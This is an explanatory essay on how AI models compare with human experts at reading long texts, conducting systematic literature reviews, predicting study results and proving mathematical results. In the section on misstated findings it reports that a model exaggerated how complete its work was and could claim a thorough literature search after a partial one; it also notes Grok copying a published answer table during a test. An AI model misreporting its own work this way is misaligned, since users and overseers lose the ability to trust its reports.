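In LongBench v2, human experts answered 53.7 percent of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than o1-preview. They could give up on a question after 15 minutes. At 238 words a minute, a person can read about 3,600 words in that time. The table applies the same speed to the typical text lengths in *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026).

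| Type of question | Questions | Median words | Hours to read | Share readable in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single document | 175 | 51,000 | 3.6 | 7% |
| Several documents | 125 | 34,000 | 2.4 | 11% |
| Learning from examples in the text | 81 | 71,000 | 5.0 | 5% |
| Code repository | 50 | 167,000 | 11.7 | 2% |
| Long dialogue | 39 | 25,000 | 1.8 | 14% |
| Tables and other structured data | 33 | 49,000 | 3.4 | 7% |

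The longest text, at 2 million words, would take 140 hours to read. The experts could search within the documents, so they read selectively, and they still did far better than guessing. Bai and colleagues also rejected questions that an expert could answer correctly in under three minutes, which removed some of the questions people found easiest.

This baseline shows that models extract answers from long texts faster than people do, and the advantage is very large. Even a model that Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* describes as notably slow starts its answer after about four minutes in the standard speed test. The baseline can't show that models understand the texts better, because the people had no time to read them.

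AA-LCR comes closer to testing understanding. Individual testers typically answered 40 to 60 percent of the questions correctly on their first attempt, below the 88.7 percent that Kimi K3 has since scored. Artificial Analysis recruited undergraduates to write and check the questions, though it describes such tasks as difficult "even for human experts". It doesn't state how long the testers had, and a typical set of documents takes just over five hours to read. The human scores come from the original version of the test, while Kimi K3's comes from the revised one.

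Testers largely agreed with the correct answers when shown them, so many of their errors were probably oversights. Artificial Analysis revised or discarded any question that no tester had answered correctly. The test results suggest that leading models now beat a typical student working alone. An accountant with a full day to compare the same company reports might do much better.

In NoCha, people who had finished the novel judged about 97 percent of the pairs correctly, 41 points more than GPT-4o. They were ordinary readers rather than literary scholars, but they had enough time and spent hours on each book. The people in LongBench v2 were experts, but they scored 43 points lower on their test. The tests are too different to compare directly, but we would expect a gap of that size if time to read the text matters more than expertise.

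Several of the most impressive model results can't be compared with a human score. Anthropic gives none for GraphWalks or ProgramBench, and Du and colleagues give none for *SagaScale*. A person would probably make many mistakes tracing random names through a million tokens by hand, so models may well be superhuman at GraphWalks. For ProgramBench, it would be natural to compare models with experienced programmers who had weeks to rebuild each program.

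These baselines neither demonstrate nor rule out superhuman understanding of long texts. GPT-4o is long out of date, so its NoCha score is weak evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The readers' 97 percent is still a useful target because it shows how well people understand a long text when they have time to finish it.

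## Literature reviews by models and by experts

Tests of long-text understanding usually supply the documents, but a researcher reviewing a field has to find them and draw conclusions from them as a whole. Literature reviews are therefore a better test of the third premise of the argument for self-redesign, that models can combine knowledge at least as well as experts.

The strictest form is the systematic review, which doctors and health agencies use to decide whether a treatment works. Its authors set their methods in advance and work through five steps:

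1. Search: collect every record that might be relevant.
2. Screening: discard the studies that don't qualify, first by title and abstract and then by full text.
3. Extraction: copy each study's design and results into a table.
4. Weighing: judge how far to trust each study and whether the studies agree.
5. Writing: explain what the evidence shows as a whole.

In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues compared six chatbots with their group's earlier review of a radioactive treatment for advanced prostate cancer. The group's search had returned 4,362 records, of which 18 qualified. Searching and screening took people about 50 hours, extracting the data 4 and writing 30. The chatbots took 5 to 30 minutes to search and screen, 15 minutes to 2 hours to extract the data and about 5 minutes to write a draft. Their results were much better on some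 steps than on others.

### Finding the right paper

*Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, September 2024) made the first strong claim that AI had overtaken experts at reviewing scientific literature. It described PaperQA2, an agent built at the research laboratory FutureHouse. PaperQA2 turns a question into keywords, searches for papers and splits them into passages. A model then summarises the most promising passages, scores their relevance and answers from the best summaries. If the agent finds too little, it can search again or follow citations from one paper to another.

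To test it, the researchers had experts write 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in very recent biology papers. Each answer had to be in the body of a paper and not in its abstract. The researchers dropped any question that a person or an AI system answered from a different source.

Nine people who had or were working towards a doctorate in biology or a related science each answered some of the questions. They had about a week and could use any online tool and their institution's journal subscriptions. They earned $3 to $12 per question, depending on how well they did. Both they and PaperQA2 could decline to answer. The table gives approximate results per 100 questions, calculated from the reported averages.

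| Result | PaperQA2 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 66 | 68 |
| Wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Declined | 22 | 8 |

PaperQA2 and the experts were about equally good at finding answers, since a difference of two questions could easily be due to chance. PaperQA2 had higher precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, at 85.2 percent against the experts' 73.8 percent. The experts were told to answer as many questions correctly as possible. If they weren't penalised for wrong answers, they had a reason to guess, which would lower their precision.

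These questions test search rather than synthesis, because each answer is in one paper. PaperQA2 matched people who had far more time. It read about 14 papers and cost $1 to $3 per question.

Ordinary chatbots did worse on a whole review. In the comparison by Sollini and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 13 of the 18 qualifying papers and ChatGPT found 9. Claude had no access to PubMed, the main medical database, so it couldn't attempt the search. Missing 5 of 18 papers could change a review's conclusion. The researchers deliberately used simple prompts, as a team without special training would, and the models date from early 2025.

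Access to papers limits even the specialised systems. PaperQA2 skips any paper whose full text it can't obtain, however relevant the title looks.

### Screening and extraction

Two measures describe how well someone screens:

sensitivity = eligible studies kept ÷ all eligible studies

specificity = ineligible studies discarded ÷ all ineligible studies

Low sensitivity is a more serious fault than low specificity. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) explains that missing eligible studies can distort the evidence, while keeping ineligible ones mainly gives people more to check.

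*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested a system called otto-SR against graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five reviews. The system had a sensitivity of 96.7 percent, compared with 81.7 percent for the researchers, and almost the same specificity, 97.9 percent against 98.1 percent. On 4,495 data items from 495 studies, it extracted 93.1 percent correctly, compared with 79.7 percent for people. According to UBC Wiki, otto-SR used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, and newer models have overtaken both.

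Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are eligible. At those rates, the results would be:

| Error | otto-SR | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies missed | 3 | 18 |
| Ineligible records kept | 208 | 188 |
| Mistakes per 100 extracted items | 7 | 20 |

Only about a third of the records that otto-SR kept would be eligible, because ineligible records are much more common than eligible ones. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* reports a sensitivity of 100 percent for the best model and 77.5 percent for the best person, with a precision above 90 percent for both. But those figures come from a balanced set of 800 records, and the precision would be far lower in a real search.

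Overall accuracy can mislead for the same reason. In the example of 10,000 records, a program that rejected every record would be 99 percent accurate. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on studies of infected joint replacements. Accuracy approached 90 percent, compared with about 70 percent in earlier research on other subjects.

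The choice of model therefore depends on whether it is worse to miss eligible studies or to keep ineligible ones. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro suited reviews that need high sensitivity, while GPT-5 kept fewer ineligible records. It also found that models could screen many abstracts in one request without a substantial loss of accuracy. Even older models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 missed few or no eligible studies in the five reviews that *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* covers.

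The developers of otto-SR also used it to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. The system found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64, though some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches. When the results were recalculated after two people had checked the system's work, an effect became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

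According to a conference summary of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the system processed all 146,276 records in two days, equivalent to about 12 years of human work. That estimate compares the system's running time with all the traditional work, so it overstates the time saved if people still check the results.

Sollini and colleagues came to a much less favourable conclusion, although their extraction results were similar. When they uploaded the 18 papers, DeepSeek R1 filled in 93 percent of the table correctly. Only 7 papers had no mistakes at all, because each needed 11 entries. If errors were independent, a system that gets 93.4 percent of entries right would complete all 11 correctly for about 47 percent of papers:

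0.934¹¹ ≈ 0.47

The two studies also treated human errors differently. Sollini's group used its own published review as the answer key, so the people had a perfect score by definition and no model could beat them. For extraction, the otto-SR researchers had reviewers settle disagreements without knowing where each answer came from, and found that one in five of the human answers was wrong.

The choice of task also matters. During the extraction test, Grok searched the web, found the group's published review and presented the table from it, so the researchers couldn't score Grok's answer.

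### Weighing the evidence

After extraction, reviewers judge each study's risk of bias, meaning how likely its design is to have distorted the result. They might ask whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, or whether the sickest ones dropped out. The answers are often not explicit in the paper.

Sollini and colleagues gave a customised version of ChatGPT the guidance for such judgements. It agreed with the human reviewers on 10 of the 18 studies. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.286:

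kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The otto-SR researchers reported much higher agreement on 345 studies, with 0.98 on a checklist for randomised trials, 0.95 on one for observational studies and 0.74 on one for diagnostic tests. They used a different statistic, which gives higher values than kappa when most studies receive the same rating, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. They gave no score for people working separately on this step, so their results don't show whether the system judges bias better than experts do.

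Reviewers also have to notice when studies disagree. In principle, this means comparing every claim in a paper with the rest of the literature, which no person can do. Skarlinski and colleagues adapted PaperQA2 to attempt this for 93 randomly chosen biology papers. The system extracted about 35 claims from each paper, searched for evidence against them and rated each claim on an 11-point scale from agreement to contradiction.

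The system reported an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper. Experts examined 100 of these, along with the system's evidence and reasoning, and agreed with 70 percent. At that rate, they would agree with about 1.64 per paper. In one case, a 2010 paper linked a protein called LEF1 with longer survival in bowel cancer, and a 2011 study linked it with shorter survival.

The researchers worried that the system's explanations had swayed the experts, so they ran a stricter test. Five experts received the same passages as the system but not its reasoning, and decided for themselves whether each claim was contradicted. They agreed with one another on 75.5 percent of the claims and with the system on 60.4 percent. Random guessing would have matched their answers half the time. The researchers suspected that the system labelled too many claims as contradicted.

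The 70 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of expert judgement, but the system can still be useful. A scientist can check each possible contradiction it lists, and might never have found the conflicting paper alone. Some will turn out to be outdated claims rather than real conflicts. For example, the system flagged an old statement that a protein occurs in only one part of the cell, which was reasonable until later research found it elsewhere.

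### Writing the review

PaperQA2 also wrote encyclopedia articles about human genes. FutureHouse compared 240 of them with the existing Wikipedia articles by asking experts to judge 375 statements without telling them which article each came from. The cited source failed to support 13.5 percent of the statements from PaperQA2 and 24.9 percent of those from Wikipedia. A PaperQA2 article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48. But volunteers write Wikipedia, so a review by specialists would be a harder comparison.

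Akari Asai, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and colleagues described OpenScholar in *Nature* in February 2026. It searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, then criticises and revises the draft. Experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine compared its answers with ones written by people who had a doctorate or were studying for one. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that the experts preferred OpenScholar's answers 51 percent of the time when it used a small model and 70 percent when it used GPT-4o. They preferred answers from GPT-4o alone 31 percent of the time.

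The main objection is that OpenScholar's answers were longer. The human answers averaged 424 words, while one version of OpenScholar averaged 706 and the other 1,447, or 1.7 and 3.4 times as many. The *Nature* paper attributes the preference mainly to broader and deeper information, which is easier to provide in a longer answer. The result therefore doesn't show whether experts would prefer OpenScholar's answers to human answers of equal length. But each OpenScholar answer cost between one and five cents, so even the 51 percent result would make it a useful tool.

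FutureHouse's PaperQA2 ran on GPT-4 Turbo, and the stronger version of OpenScholar ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Both models are old, so the two systems' results are best read as a minimum for what similar software could do with a current model.

A newer test nevertheless favours people. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 researchers who had written AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. These researchers made about 3,000 judgements between pairs of anonymous review drafts. AI systems won 23 percent of their matches against human drafts (208 of 904), excluding those without a clear winner.

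The largest gaps were in how the drafts organised the field and in the research they suggested. On both, GPT-5.2, the best system overall, trailed people by about 200 points on a rating scale like the one used in chess. A gap of that size corresponds to winning about 24 percent of matches:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(200 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.24

Organisation also best predicted which drafts researchers found most useful, ahead of the number of relevant papers a draft covered. A good structure can show, for example, that three apparently different training methods all depend on the same assumption. Zhao and colleagues write that AI drafts often resembled efficient bibliographies, and that making them longer didn't automatically improve their structure. So length alone may not explain OpenScholar's success, though its short answers to specific questions needed less organisation than a survey of a field.

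*Bloom-Eval* (2026) used a test based on more than 3,000 papers and similarly found that leading systems handle a survey's format well but integrate knowledge poorly. Sollini and colleagues judged none of their chatbots' drafts satisfactory, even after giving the chatbots the papers, tables and figures. Most of the drafts were much too short.

*Bohrium + SciMaster* (2025) reports the opposite for SurveyMaster, a system that reduces each paper to a card listing its problem, methods, data and conclusions, then groups the cards and writes each section from them. In one case, SurveyMaster analysed about 1,000 papers on machine-learned models of atoms and produced a survey of more than 70 pages. Its developers say it cuts months of expert work to hours.

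According to *Automating cognitive distillation for expert-level scientific literature synthesis*, SurveyMaster now draws on a database of 160 million papers and builds each review around a small set of core ones. On its developers' own benchmark of 100 tasks in ten disciplines, it matched or exceeded expert reviews in relevance, coverage, coherence and critical analysis. SurveyMaster starts its search from existing surveys, so some of the organisation of its reviews may come from earlier human reviewers. It would have less of this help in a field that nobody has reviewed.

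SurveyMaster was not among the systems that Zhao and colleagues rated highest. A direct contest judged by outside experts would be better evidence than either result. Zhao and colleagues found that standard AI judges' rankings of the drafts had a correlation of only 0.47 with experts' rankings, and that these judges were least reliable on structure and research suggestions. After they calibrated a judge with expert decisions, the correlation rose to 0.79.

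### Scoring research reports

Many people now ask AI systems for reports on subjects outside academic science. *DRACO* (2026) tests such reports with 100 tasks in ten areas, including finance, medicine and shopping. The tasks are based on requests to Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity chose requests from users who were dissatisfied with the original answers, then made the requests more specific and often broader.

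Twenty-six experts helped write the marking criteria, about 39 for each task. Around half concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover analysis, presentation and citations. An AI judge decides whether a report meets each criterion. The score is:

score = total weight of criteria met ÷ total of all positive weights

Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights. A report that earned 80 of 100 possible points but contained a false claim worth −25 would score 55 percent. Dangerous medical advice can subtract 500 points, enough to cancel everything else the report earned.

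In the first results, Perplexity's system led with 70.5 percent and a system based on OpenAI's o4-mini came last with 41.9 percent. Perplexity's system ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 59.8 percent with only basic search and code tools, so the surrounding software added about 11 points. Perplexity had an obvious interest in the result, but it sent tasks back for revision if its own system scored above 90 percent, which would tend to reduce its lead.

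Later scores are hard to compare with these because the judges differ. Steel.dev lists results from different judges, and Anthropic switched to Claude Opus 4.6 because the original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was no longer available. Changing the judge can move a score by 10 to 25 points while leaving the order of the systems the same. *DRACO* also gives no score for human analysts, so it can rank research systems but can't show whether a report that scores 70 percent is better or worse than a professional's.

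### From invented citations to misstated findings

The best-known error in AI-written reviews has been the invented reference. In the OpenScholar study, GPT-4o fabricated citations about 78 to 90 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026). It was working without OpenScholar's search, so it had to produce titles and authors from its weights, which store rare facts unreliably. The researchers found no invented references in OpenScholar's answers on computer science or biomedicine, because the system cites papers it has retrieved.

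Sollini and colleagues saw the same change within two months. In February 2025, Gemini listed 30 papers that didn't exist and none that qualified. In April, a newer version with a research mode listed 13 qualifying papers and invented none.

Search doesn't guarantee good citations. *DREAM* (2026) tested two open-source research agents, one of them running on Claude Opus 4.6, that scored close to zero for citations because they rarely linked a claim to a specific source. Their reports read well, but a reader would have had to find the evidence again to check them.

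Errors are harder to spot when the cited paper is real but found something slightly different. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations but occasionally misrepresented earlier findings, which only someone familiar with the field would catch. The evaluators were testing the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry. They used a version without the usual safeguards, and its weaknesses were probably somewhat more pronounced. Anthropic's staff also found that the model exaggerated how complete its work was. In a literature review, it could claim to have searched thoroughly after only a partial search.

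Many misstatements are overgeneralisations. A trial might find that a drug lowered blood pressure in men over 60 during a 12-week study, and a summary might say only that the drug lowers blood pressure. The summary resembles the paper's finding, but a doctor could apply it to the wrong patients. *DeepSurvey* (2026) attributes 51 percent of the citation errors in AutoSurvey, an earlier survey-writing system, to overgeneralisation. It suggests that AutoSurvey relied on what it had learned in training instead of the text it had retrieved. AutoSurvey, like other systems that *SurGE* (2025) describes, writes an outline first and then fills it in.

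In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries that ten models had written of scientific texts. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for models as for people summarising the same articles. Asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem.

People misstate findings too. In 2025, Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas combined 46 studies of citations in medical journals and found that about 17 percent of citations did not correctly represent the source. About half of those errors were serious. A model's review can therefore contain some misstatements and still be as accurate as a typical human one. However, human authors usually know their subject and can correct an error when a colleague points it out. A user who asks a model to review an unfamiliar field would find errors hard to notice.

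### Results that nobody published

Even a perfect summary of the literature can be wrong, because researchers and journals tend to publish positive results. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues checked whether and how medical journals had reported 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and researchers had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they had left 22 unpublished, presented 11 as positive and published only 3 in line with the FDA's judgement.

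A reader of the journals would therefore have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94 percent) appeared positive. The true share of positive trials was 51 percent. A model that read every article without error would have reached the same wrong conclusion as a careful person.

Medical reviewers can partly correct for this by checking registries, which list trials before anyone knows the results. Machine learning has no comparable system, and researchers seldom write papers about training methods that didn't work. A model that has read all the papers on the laboratory's shelf has mostly read about successes, and may recommend an idea that several teams have already tried and abandoned. Specialists often hear about these failures from colleagues. An agent could learn about them from a laboratory's internal records, but only if the laboratory kept those records and gave it access.

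## Whether wide reading produces new ideas

A literature review reports what other people have found, so even a perfect review of the laboratory's hundred papers would contain no new training method. A reader can go beyond summary by linking findings nobody has linked, predicting an experiment's result before seeing it, or inventing a method no source contains. Linking is a demanding form of synthesis, and prediction is part of research judgement.

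### Linking two literatures

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten in the cold. Swanson ran no experiments. Researchers had published about 2,000 articles on Raynaud's disease and about 1,000 on dietary fish oil, but the two sets of articles did not cite each other. The Raynaud's articles connected the disease with thick blood, platelets that clump too easily, and overreactive blood vessels. The fish oil articles reported that the oil improved all three.

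*How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, an essay on Swanson's work, describes the general pattern. If some articles link A with B, and others link B with C, a reader can propose a link between A and C that nobody has published. Here A is fish oil, B is blood circulation and C is Raynaud's disease.

Doctors at Albany Medical College later tested fish oil in a small controlled trial of 32 patients. They concluded that it may help patients tolerate cold and delay the onset of spasms, as Swanson reported in a 1989 letter. The benefit appeared only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

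Swanson found this link among about 3,000 articles, so one might expect a model trained on millions to find many such links. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that had memorised so much had not made discoveries this way.

One reason is that there are far too many possible links to test. The US National Library of Medicine indexes medical articles under roughly 30,000 subject headings, which form this many pairs:

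30,000 × 29,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 450 million

Many of these pairs share some B, because subjects such as inflammation come up almost everywhere in medicine. If one pair in a thousand looked promising, a reader would have 450,000 hypotheses, and testing each in a 32-patient trial would require 14.4 million patients. Part of Swanson's achievement was choosing a link worth testing.

The way models learn may be another reason. Training on an article about fish oil, and much later on one about Raynaud's disease, changes the weights twice, but nothing in the process makes the model compare the two. The model may compare them only when a user asks about both, and that user has already done half the work of finding the link. An agent could compare pairs of articles systematically, but somebody would still have to choose from a very long list of possible links.

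### Predicting the result of a study

Being able to guess how a test will turn out makes it easier to choose which link to test. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes BrainBench, a benchmark that measures this skill. Each question shows two versions of the abstract of a 2023 neuroscience paper, and the model or person has to pick the original. The altered version has the same background and methods but a different result, written by an expert or by GPT-4. For example, the original might report that activity in a brain region rose during a task, and the altered version that it fell.

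Fifteen general-purpose models averaged 81.4 percent, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. If people and models either know an answer or guess, the share they know is:

share known = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this measure, the models scored 63 percent and the neuroscientists 27 percent. Even the people who rated themselves most expert on a question's topic got only 66.2 percent right. Luo and colleagues then trained one model further on neuroscience papers, which added about three points. Both models and people were right more often when they were more confident, so a researcher could reasonably give more weight to a confident prediction.

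A model could simply recognise an abstract it had seen in training. To check, the researchers compared how well each model predicted an abstract with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Memorised text, such as the Gettysburg Address, is much easier for a model to predict than its compressed size would suggest, but the abstracts showed no sign of this. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to be in their training data, than on later ones. Their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the background and methods, so they were not just judging whether the result sounded plausible on its own.

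BrainBench tests only part of what scientists do when they predict a result, because somebody else had already chosen the experiment and narrowed the possible outcomes to two. Authors also write an abstract's background after they know the result, so the wording may hint at the answer. Every question came from a published paper, so a model could score higher by learning which results journals tend to publish.

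In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues trained small models on neuroscience text with the characters in reverse order, and these models also beat the experts. The models may have learned statistical patterns in a field's findings without reasoning as a scientist would. If their predictions were right, a laboratory might still use them to decide which of twenty experiments to run.

### The mathematics results of 2026

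The best evidence that models can invent comes from mathematics. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the maximum number of these pairs could grow only very slightly faster than the number of points, and the model found arrangements in which it grows faster than that.

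Quanta Magazine (2026) describes this as the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and reports that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. That connection is much like the links Swanson looked for, except that mathematicians could check the proof without running a trial. They substantially improved the result within weeks.

A much larger effort went into the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On September 8 OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can blow up under a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows.

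OpenAI used an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the problem, at a cost of "millions of dollars". They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had worked the whole time, they would have spent 880,000 hours in total, or about a century for a single agent. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

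Others tried this approach before the agents did, and mathematicians dispute who deserves the credit. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had seen a possible way to break the equations using a part that others often overlooked. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up their approach about a year earlier, with help from language models. Scientific American reports that on August 15 they proved blowup for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction.

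OpenAI began its own attempt on September 1, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Buckmaster had put all the project's drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and asked the company whether its model had trained on them or could access them. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Buckmaster says that OpenAI did not answer a second question, about training. Scientific American reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations.

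Even if the agents never used the drafts, the rumours gave OpenAI reason to think a solution was within reach. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without outside force, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

On October 6 OpenAI released hundreds more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns large sets of equations such as *x* − *y* = 3, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The conjecture is that even if some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1 percent is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The conjecture implies that for many practical optimisation problems,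 the standard approximate methods are about as good as fast methods can be.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes Moshkovitz's first reactions, including the remark that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can reveal errors. Moshkovitz also found that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help and that its citations were often irrelevant.

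Three weeks later, after studying the proof with Khot and others, Moshkovitz described the innovation more calmly as "Hadamard with a noise test" in a talk abstract reproduced in *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026). The Hadamard code and noise tests are both decades old. The construction is still new, but experts can now relate it to things they know, which is also how human inventions often become less mysterious.

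People were working on similar ideas. Dor Minzer and two doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had used a new code of their own to prove a weaker, related conjecture. Minzer had been working on such problems for seven years. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that the three posted their 95-page paper on September 14, three days after Minzer heard that OpenAI might have proved the full conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat the Machines* (2026) calls their paper a milestone in its own right.

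Some of the October results are new algorithms. One multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps, compared with about *n*^2.373 for earlier methods, and Aaronson calls its approach completely different. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so a practical improvement would help AI developers directly. But methods of this kind tend to be faster only for impossibly large matrices, and Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results.

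### Reading, search and checking

Reading contributed to these proofs. A model that had never read about the distant branch of mathematics could not have used it on the Erdős problem, and the Unique Games proof draws heavily on earlier work. But models had read a great deal of mathematics long before 2026. GPT-4 proved nothing comparable in 2023, and the largest disclosed training corpora have not grown since 2025. Since GPT-4, developers have improved post-training and used far more computing power on each problem, so reading was probably necessary for these results but not sufficient.

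Most of the October results, unlike the Navier–Stokes effort, did not require an enormous search. According to Aaronson's later updates, OpenAI gave about 4,000 open problems to its latest internal model, which solved about 10 percent of them. The solutions took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of OpenAI's Pro service.

OpenAI had already solved ten problems in August for less than $2,000 each, after at least a decade without progress on the main question. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company did not say how many attempts had failed. OpenAI's Noam Brown confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

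A success rate of 10 percent is surprisingly high for problems on which whole communities have spent years. But many of the solved problems may have been easier than anyone had realised. Mathematicians can give each hard problem only limited attention, and a model that tries 4,000 of them will find the ones that people gave up on too early.

Search depends on checking. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

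1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *p* is one in a thousand, ten attempts have about a 1 percent chance of producing a correct proof, and 10,000 attempts have a 99.995 percent chance. But the 10,000 attempts would produce about ten correct proofs and 9,990 wrong ones, many of which might look convincing. The search is useful only if somebody can pick out the correct ones with little effort, and a computer can do this using Lean.

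Results without such a check were less reliable. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 because of a sign error, Huxiu reports. OpenAI acknowledges in its notes that some results without a Lean version "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release. Researchers in most sciences have no equivalent of Lean and must run experiments to find out whether an idea works.

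### Fewer new ideas in biology

The experts who found that Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes misstated earlier research also judged its ideas on open-ended problems in biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic, the model "reliably recombined and extended published knowledge", but it rarely produced approaches that the reviewers considered genuinely novel. Both specialists and generalists said it didn't give them ideas they didn't already have. It tended to propose the same design however they prompted it. When it went beyond the literature, they needed their own expertise to tell promising ideas from speculation.

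In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert on language models for 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest score for innovation.

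The model's wide reading seems to have helped here by bringing generalists close to specialists' level. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Specialists still had an advantage in technical details. For example, they noticed that several resistance genes acted on connected pathways and could interfere with one another, which the model had not pointed out.

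The same model did much better on a biology task with a numerical score. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied unpublished measurements of RNA sequences without explaining what they measured. Participants had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score as high as possible. Dyno had previously given the task to 57 people at the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, and allowed them two to three hours. Mythos 5.1's average beat at least 75 percent of them on design and 90 percent on prediction, and one of its eight attempts predicted better than the best person. Its results improved when it could read scored reports of an earlier model's attempts.

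The subject alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between mathematics and open-ended biology. In the RNA task, a model can hold back some of the measurements, test its predictions on them and discard those that fail, whereas testing a plan to protect a crop means growing plants and waiting. Developers can also reward a model in training for thousands of correct proofs or working programs, but they have no quick way to reward a good research plan, so models get less practice at producing one.

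Repeated attempts also help little if they all produce the same design. The formula for the chance of success assumes independent attempts, so 10,000 copies of one design count as one attempt. A person with an unusual background or a stubborn hunch may try something that seems unpromising based on the literature. A model trained to predict what usually comes next may be less likely to do so, although the Unique Games proof shows that models can produce very unusual constructions.

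Anthropic's result depends on the reviewers' judgement of what was novel, and Anthropic did not report how often biologists without the model would have produced a novel approach in the same time. Most scientists' plans also recombine published work. The testers mainly used the version without the usual safeguards, but Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the finished model.

New training methods fall between the two cases. A computer can score them, but each test requires training a model, which can take days on many chips.

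### A model that knows nothing after 1911

When a model's training data contains almost everything, it is hard to tell whether the model has invented something or recalled it. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He said that a system able to do this would count as artificial general intelligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

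The choice of year matters a great deal because a corpus ending in 1911 would already include the central idea behind general relativity, the equivalence principle, which Einstein published in 1907. A person in a closed lift cannot tell whether they feel gravity or steady acceleration, and Einstein took this to mean that the two are physically equivalent. The corpus would also include measurements showing that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, which a model could use to check a new theory.

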